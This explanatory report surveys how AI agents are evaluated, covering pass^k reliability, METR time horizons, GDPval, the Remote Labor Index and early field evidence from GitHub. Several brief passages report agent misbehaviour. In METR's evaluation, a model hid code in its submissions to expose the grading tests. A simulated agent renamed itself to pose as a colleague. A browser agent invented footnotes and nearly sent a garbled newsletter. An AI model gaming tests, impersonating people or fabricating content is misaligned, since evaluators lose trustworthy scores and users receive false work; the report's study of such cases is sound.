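Most GAIA and WebArena scores come from one attempt at each task. Even when the grading is correct, these scores don't show whether an agent would succeed at the same tasks on every run or its successes would vary. This matters to an employer who needs the same job done every week.

### Pass^k and τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference. The agent acts as a customer service assistant for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and a language model plays the customer. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, so she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent has to look up the order, work out and tell her both amounts, and book the return. A program then compares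 the shop's database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent mentioned both amounts.

The wording of the simulated customer's messages changes between runs, so repeating a task tests both whether the agent can cope with small changes in the conversation and how much its own behaviour varies.

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If the agent's chance of success on a particular task is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all k is pᵏ. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

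Two invented agents both score 70%. Agent A has a 70% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 40% chance on the rest. Agent B's pass^3 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4³, or 53%.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Pass^3 (three successes out of three) | 34% | 53% |
| Pass^8 (eight out of eight) | 6% | 50% |
| Pass@3 (at least one out of three) | 97% | 89% |

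Agent B is better for work that has to succeed every time, and Agent A is better when someone can easily pick out a good attempt from several.

Researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of those choices contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

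In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had the same chance of success on every task, like agent A, and 61.2% if it had always succeeded or always failed on each task. So it could do some of the tasks reliably, but it succeeded at many of the others only on some attempts.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts later versions of the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the one-attempt success rate to separate consistency from ability. The ratio is 0.49 for agent A and 0.76 for agent B. A ratio of 1 means perfect consistency, but a very weak agent can reach it by always succeeding on the same few tasks, so the ratio is useful only alongside the success rate.

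Repeated runs are also expensive. Running Claude Opus 4 once on GAIA's validation set cost $666 with the cheaper of its two scaffolds, so five runs would have cost over $3,300.

### Reliability on GAIA

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton, reports such repeated runs for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They range from early 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted all 165 public GAIA questions five times in the same scaffold. The researchers also ran the questions in five rewordings, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was.

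They calculated several measures from these runs:

- **Outcome consistency** is (2p − 1)² for each question, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, averaged over the questions. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.
- **Calibration** shows how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right.
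- **Discrimination** is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5.
- **Robustness to rewording** is the agent's accuracy on the reworded questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1.

The table shows four of the 15 agents on the Princeton group's results page, *Benchmark*. The pass^2 estimates are calculated from accuracy and outcome consistency, assuming the page uses the formula above.

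| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Pass^2 (estimated) | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The gap between the agents with 68.5% and 62.8% accuracy more than doubles when they have to answer correctly twice. The weakest agent is as consistent as the strongest because it nearly always fails the same questions.

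According to the Princeton group, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over two years of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a question in more ways and don't always use the same one.

This finding depends on how reliability is defined. The researchers averaged consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates into an overall score, and deliberately left out accuracy. If reliability means only the chance that an agent answers correctly twice in a row, it ranges from about 8% for the weakest agent to 74% for the strongest. The researchers concede that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. They also argue that, among equally accurate agents, an employer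 can plan around one that always fails on the same tasks.

The lack of progress probably matters most for confidence estimates. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not, and in some of the newest models it has got worse. An agent that gets 79% of its answers right and reports 79% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The most accurate agent's discrimination of 0.57 is not much better than that.

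Rewording the questions also reduced accuracy more than tool failures did. All but one of the agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but their robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1. With reworded questions, the most accurate agent would fall from 79% to about 70%. Some of this loss may be due to the rewordings themselves, which GPT-4o wrote, because GAIA's questions are so precise that a small change in wording can change the answer.

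The Princeton group used one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledges that other scaffolds could give different results. It also set the models' randomness as low as their developers allow, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. On τ-bench, it used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

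### METR's time horizon

Repeated runs measure how reliably an agent completes a given set of tasks, but not how long a task it can manage. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five.

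*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the method, which has four stages:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can mark. The original 170 took people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One short task is picking out a script from a list of four file names, which takes about three seconds, and one long task is speeding up a financial testing program, which takes eight hours.
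2. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks against the clock. METR used over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had timed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study.
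4. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, with success on one axis and task length on the other.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two points fit a shallow curve with a β of about 0.58, on which the agent would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate.

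| Model | Added by METR | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. The 50% horizon alone would suggest rapid progress, but an employer who needed four successes out of five would hardly have noticed a change. Both horizons were much longer for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR had switched to a revised suite by then, so the comparison is approximate.

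The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at the same task twice. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success was 50% on each of the remaining tasks, its pass^3 would be about 38%, compared with 12.5% for an agent with a 50% chance on every task.

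### How far to trust the horizons

The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR has few tasks that the best agents fail. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but the larger set was soon too small. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, the data can't show where its success rate would drop to 50%. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, so the estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show how much better it is than its predecessors.

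In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside this range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both fall between two and 30 minutes, where a small improvement in an agent could move its horizon by many minutes.

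The way runs are scored can also change the figures. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its final answer. Suppose that in 20 runs on long tasks an agent succeeds honestly eight times, cheats six times and fails six times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the cheating runs are left out. The scoring rule could therefore determine whether the 50% horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks. Counting cheating as failure seems the safest choice for predicting useful work, though an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

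METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons also grew exponentially there, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so an agent with a horizon of several hours in programming may not be able to do bookkeeping tasks of the same length.

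Even within programming, a task's length on METR's scale differs from the time an employer's own staff would need, because METR timed skilled people who were new to the project. On some repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an hour-long task on METR's scale would take somebody who knew the project 3 to 12 minutes. METR also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on tidy tasks of the same length.

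In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between test tasks and real work is larger still. Using the companies' published figures on their internal work, he puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he includes an allowance for faulty tools and impossible requests. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 to 41 times too long, but those estimates are extrapolated from another index of AI capability, not measured by METR. Compared with the three hours measured for Claude Mythos Preview, the gap is about 11 to 20 times, or somewhat larger if that model's 80% horizon is four hours, as Naam reads it. The companies also used different models and counted tasks differently, and if their staff timed tasks as experts on the project, METR's own contractor comparison could account for much of the difference.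 Naam's figures are good evidence against applying METR's hours directly to office work, but weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

METR has since moved towards harder and less tidy tasks. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of judging conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but agents did worse on tasks where success is a matter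 of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Such results are hard to plot on the same curve as results from programming tasks, because no program can mark the work.

### Steps, minutes and dollars

Step count and human completion time can rank the same tasks differently, because human time includes thinking, while step count measures how many chances there are to make a mistake. Finding a fault in a molecular simulation took METR's experts nine minutes, most of which they probably spent thinking, and the repair might be one small edit. Returning a kettle takes 20 browser actions but hardly any thought.

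The time a task takes depends more on the person than the number of necessary steps does, as METR's contractors show. Two people repairing the same program may make similar edits even if one first spends three hours finding the right file. A count of only the necessary steps would leave out that search, but a count of everything the person did would include it.

The two measures also differ on repetitive work. Ordering 50 kettles separately takes 450 steps, nine per order. METR would call this a 12-minute task done 50 times, because 50 people could each place one order. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but a customer may need all 50 orders to be right. If each order independently has a 99% chance of success, the agent has only about a 61% chance of completing the batch without a mistake.

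For GAIA, counting steps and tools may measure difficulty better than counting minutes. People's average times at all three levels are within the range where Fithian found little relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, yet GPT-4's score fell to zero at Level 3. Fithian studied software tasks, so his result may not apply to online research, but GAIA's levels clearly captured something that made questions harder for GPT-4.

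Neither unit includes the price of the work. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon" for this, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, and the agent is cheaper only below it. METR tried it on the same kind of training contest that it later used for Claude Opus 5.5, where human experts spend roughly $2,500 worth of time for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had up to $10,000 each to spend, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is little evidence about other work. But the measure counts partial progress, which a pass-or-fail mark can't.

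### What success rate does the work need?

The earlier calculation for the kettle order works for any job. If m is the time by hand, v the time to check each result and r the time to repair a failure, the agent saves time when its success rate S satisfies

S > 1 − (m − v)/r

The table applies this to some invented jobs, including both versions of the kettle order. It leaves out the price of the agent and the cost of setting it up.

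| Job | By hand | Checking | Repairing a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program that automatic tests can check | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 8% |
| Order a kettle, with quick repairs | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Order a kettle, with returns by post | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 60 minutes | 83% |
| Order supplies with nobody checking | 12 minutes | None | 4 hours | 95% |
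| Pay an invoice, with a risk of paying the wrong company | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 hours | 98.7% |

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using for the program, because the tests reveal a failure quickly and the programmer loses little by starting again. The unchecked orders need the 95% that Su suggested for many unattended uses. The Princeton group also argues that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. It attributes the wide use of coding assistants partly to programmers reviewing their output. As an extreme case, it cites American aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

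For most of these jobs, the 50% horizon is the wrong figure to use. If Claude Opus 4.5's curve held at higher success rates, its horizon would be about seven minutes at 90% and two minutes at 95%. These are rough extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish horizons at such rates. It expects these horizons to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, but measuring them would take many more short tasks. For example, to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 independent tasks with no failures, and a single grading error could invalidate the result.

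## Work-sample studies: agents on tasks that people are paid to do

Programs can mark most GAIA and WebArena tasks, but the paid jobs in work-sample studies usually end in a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a video, whose quality can vary in many ways. Some of these studies therefore have people compare the agent's deliverable with one by an experienced worker. The jobs also take much longer. The students who set WebArena's human baseline took under two minutes per task, while professionals in work-sample studies took between two and 29 hours on average, depending on the study.

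### GDPval: office work compared with an expert's

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose the occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they took the mostly computer-based occupations with the largest total wages. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, and at least three people reviewed each task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, summarise one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation for a possible client. The agent gets the client's request and a price list, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards and deliver an Excel file.

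An expert in the relevant occupation grades each model's deliverable by comparing it with a human's, without being told which is which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The published scores cover 220 public tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. The experts could sometimes guess the author, since Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

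Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original tests, with 47.6% of its deliverables judged as good as or better than the expert's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Because ties count in the model's favour, parity at that tie rate is 57%, the share of comparisons that each of two equally good experts would win or tie. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore well past parity on these tasks.

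Newer models are harder to place on this scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. According to Brand and Burnham, a language model judges this version by comparing AI systems' outputs with one another, with no human work included, so the results don't show how a model compares with an expert. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the judge would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Astra also took far fewer turns per task (24 compared with 45), so it may have stopped too early.

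### Would these models save an expert time?

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what the scores mean for someone who delegates her work. On average, an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks herself and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose she tries GPT-5 once, which takes about four and a half minutes, and redoes the whole task if she isn't satisfied. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so her average time is

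4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This saves her about 44 minutes, or 11%. With o4-mini, which had a win rate of 29.1%, she would roughly break even, and with GPT-4o, at 12.5%, she would lose time. With a win rate of 74% and the other figures unchanged, she would average about 219 minutes. Even if the model's work always satisfied her, she would still spend nearly two hours reviewing it, so she could work at most about 3.6 times as fast.

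The estimate understates the model's usefulness in one respect, because an expert could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. When other experts reviewed the deliverables that had lost for GPT-5, they rated nearly half as acceptable but worse than the human's. They disagreed with the original verdict on another 23%.

But the estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors. The experts rated about 3% of the losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, a little under 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. An expert who spent two hours reviewing each deliverable would probably catch most of these. A firm that skipped the review might send a client about one catastrophic deliverable in every 55.

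### The Remote Labor Index: finished freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected work that freelancers had already done, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the freelancer's finished work. The researchers gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers and, after checking them and adding some from other sources, kept 240, worth $143,991 in total. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. One of the longest took 60 hours and involved using photographs to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

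Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI deliverable passes if at least two of them think that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The human level on this measure is below 100%, because a second freelancer with the same brief would presumably do worse than the first on some projects. An agent exactly as good as the freelancers might score not much more than 50%.

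In the original tests, no agent came close to that. The best one, a commercial agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. They were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper jobs. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had ordered eight minutes. The successes included sound effects for a retro game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

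The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Gross failures such as an empty file are easy to judge, but the agreement rate shows little about how reliably people can judge work that is nearly good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables improve.

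Scores have risen considerably since then. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that developed the index with Scale AI, reports newer results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or about 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be luck, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be.

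The agents' setup improved along with the models. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each deliverable until it accepted it or the budget ran out. Some of the original tests had allowed one hour and supplied little relevant software. No published comparison separates the effect of the models from that of the setup. Better tools evidently weren't enough on their own, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75% even with an upgraded setup and a much longer time limit.

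Fable 5 also had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. If every run had used the full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the $600 average value of a project in the index. Most runs finished below the limit, so the true figure must be lower, but neither figure includes the cost of finding the one deliverable in six that a client would accept.

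An attempt to replace the human evaluators shows how difficult that checking is. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many of the earlier models' deliverables as people did. It then passed far too many deliverables from new models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with the 6.25% that people had passed. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator but a crude, untextured 3D model, a flaw that a judge looking only at the picture would miss. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was usable for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they could do.

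### APEX-Agents and TheAgentCompany

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent only the files it needs, whereas office workers usually have to find them first. The recruitment company Mercor tried to include this search in APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. One task is to work out whether the data exposed in a particular breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder for this task holds details of the breach and articles on the law, but also files on another client and on privacy laws from elsewhere.

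These tasks take experts about two hours, and roughly 90% of them end in a written answer. A language model checks the answer against a list of facts it should contain, so the score measures correctness, not whether an expert would have done better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30%. Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffold lowered this score by making the model manage 79 separate tools. The task writers also used language models to make the tasks harder, so the agent might be able to do a larger share of the tasks in an ordinary week at a bank.

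TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm in which an agent may have to message a co-worker to get what it needs. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" when it couldn't find the right colleague was working in a simulated company of this kind. TheAgentCompany uses tasks written for the test instead of finished work, so it is further from a work sample than the freelance projects are. But it covers work that depends on talking to other people, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out.

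### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

Suppose a kettle manufacturer wants a price quotation to send to a hotel chain, which is a typical GDPval task, and a short animated film of its new kettle, which is typical of the Remote Labor Index. In early 2026, the best AI models would probably have matched an expert on the quotation but failed badly on the film. The table, which mostly follows Brand and Burnham's comparison, shows how the tests differ.

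| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their work | Mostly finished freelance projects | Professionals wrote them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | Much that is irrelevant |
| Typical deliverable | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Written answers |
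| Standard | As good as the expert's work | As good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Contains the required facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Task length probably isn't the main reason for the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A few huge projects inflate the averages, and the medians are closer, at 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks and 11.5 for the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Models won less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Brand and Burnham suspect that multimedia projects take people so long because they involve many fiddly details. APEX-Agents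 has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its top score was only 30%, which is also evidence against length as the main reason.

Differences in context can't explain the gap either, because both tests give the agent everything it needs. Context does affect how far the scores apply to ordinary jobs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse.

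The two acceptance standards are more similar than they appear, because an agent has to match a professional's work to pass either test. The freelance standard is somewhat stricter, since a client could still reject a deliverable that is only as good as a mediocre original. But many of the failed projects had missing parts or files that wouldn't open, and would have failed under GDPval's standard too.

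The remaining difference, the type of deliverable, seems to matter most. Agents are poor at inspecting and correcting what they have made, which hurts them more on a film than on a quotation. The weakness was visible even in GDPval, where black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. When Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to turn each page into an image and inspect it, the share of runs in which the agent did so rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared. Together with some changes to the scaffold, the instructions raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points. An animated film has thousands of frames to inspect, and the agent also has to operate the program that makes them. Photoshop and Fusion 360, which many designers use, wouldn't run on the Linux desktops in the original freelance tests, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes.

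### Epoch AI on what the scores mean

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think even a perfect score would mean AI could take over whole jobs. In all three, as in the tests Shunyu Yao criticised, the agent gets its instructions only once and doesn't need to know the company's policies or plans. They think agents that score high would change office work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

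The analysis seems right about what the tests leave out, but the claim that scores will track usefulness is less secure, because the analysis compares the benchmarks only with one another and not with any measure of what firms gain. A study summarised in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* also found that GDPval covered 47.8% of the work activities in its classification, more than any other agent benchmark, and that all the benchmarks together covered only 56.5%.

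Brand and Burnham also found that GDPval is becoming outdated. More than half of its tasks depend on web research, and about 5% ask the agent to look ahead to a period that has now passed. An agent asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 can now look up what happened.

### A researcher tries to hand over his own job

In February 2026, Epoch's Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from the organisation's own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he would normally put into getting help from AI, and judged whether he would use the result.

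The first task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working page that looked good, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios. For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data that Ho supplied. After giving it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, he still decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier than correcting it.

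The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter, which takes Ho about two hours but hardly any thought. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, transferred the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

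Ho gave agents a 50% chance of doing the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. Epoch AI presents this order as a warning against predicting what agents can do from how hard people find a task, since Ho finds the article much easier than the web page. He did not expect to lose his job once agents could do all three, because he would move on to work they still couldn't do.

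One person's verdict on three of his own tasks is weak evidence about jobs in general, and Ho acknowledges that more practised users might have got better results. But nobody had adapted the tasks for a test, and Ho was judging results that he would have had to use himself.

Epoch has since turned the idea into a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the marking criteria. An agent could score well on this measure without completing any task. A further round of tests included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

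### Do GAIA and WebArena scores predict these results?

If GAIA and WebArena are good proxies for paid work, models that do better on them should also do better on work samples, and large gains on one should come with large gains on the other. The table shows three models that have both a benchmark score and a work-sample score. The GAIA scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the WebArena score comes from Steel.dev's list.

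| Model | GAIA or WebArena | Work sample |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GAIA: 58.2% | GDPval: 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | GAIA: 25.5% in one run | GDPval: 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | WebArena: 68.0% | Remote Labor Index: 2.1% |

o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 rank in opposite orders on GAIA and GDPval. Scaffolds explain this reversal more than the models do, since the slightly older Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% on GAIA in the same project. A single GAIA score can evidently be a poor guide to a model's ability at work because it can misrepresent the model's ability on GAIA itself.

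Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about ten points below the students on WebArena but completed only five of the 240 freelance projects. The scaffolds also differed here, but no plausible change of scaffold would close a gap that large. WebArena has no tasks that involve making a film or a 3D model, so its scores could hardly have predicted this result.

Even two work-sample tests can give very different measures of how much a model has improved. On GDPval, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest setting won or tied 71% of its comparisons. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists scores of 1.67% for GPT-5 and 2.5% for GPT-5.2 at a medium setting, a gain of two projects.

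Even if GAIA and work-sample studies ranked models in the same order, that would be weak evidence that GAIA is a good proxy for paid work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. A chess test might therefore rank models in much the same order as GAIA, even though chess doesn't measure office work. A forecaster can reasonably expect a leading model on GAIA to be among the better ones at paid work, but needs work samples to estimate how much of that work it can do.

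Ho's copying task resembles WebArena more closely because it consists largely of clicking and typing on websites. In the month he published his results, the best WebArena agent completed nearly three quarters of the benchmark's tasks. Ho used different agents, and one failure is weak evidence, but his task was also much longer than most WebArena tasks and required every footnote to be correct.

A better test would run the same agents, with their scaffolds fixed, through GAIA, WebArena and the freelance projects. The freelance projects would be the expensive part. Running each agent on them could cost up to $12,000 at $50 per project, and three evaluators would need about 137 hours in total to judge its work at the original average of 11.4 minutes per judgement.

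## Field evidence: what happens when agents are used at work

The most detailed field evidence comes from programming, where many people use agents and most of the work leaves a dated record. Programmers save their changes in small bundles called commits. They propose larger sets of changes in pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before they enter the project. The project's owners periodically publish a new version, called a release. Researchers can use these records to check whether faster coding leads to more finished software.

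### More code, but only slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts software projects. They looked at autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. They compared each developer who took up a tool with one who had been about equally active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Current non-users would have been a poor comparison because many may use AI privately.

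The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain comes without autonomous agents. Autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer raise commits by about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brings the total increase to 180%.

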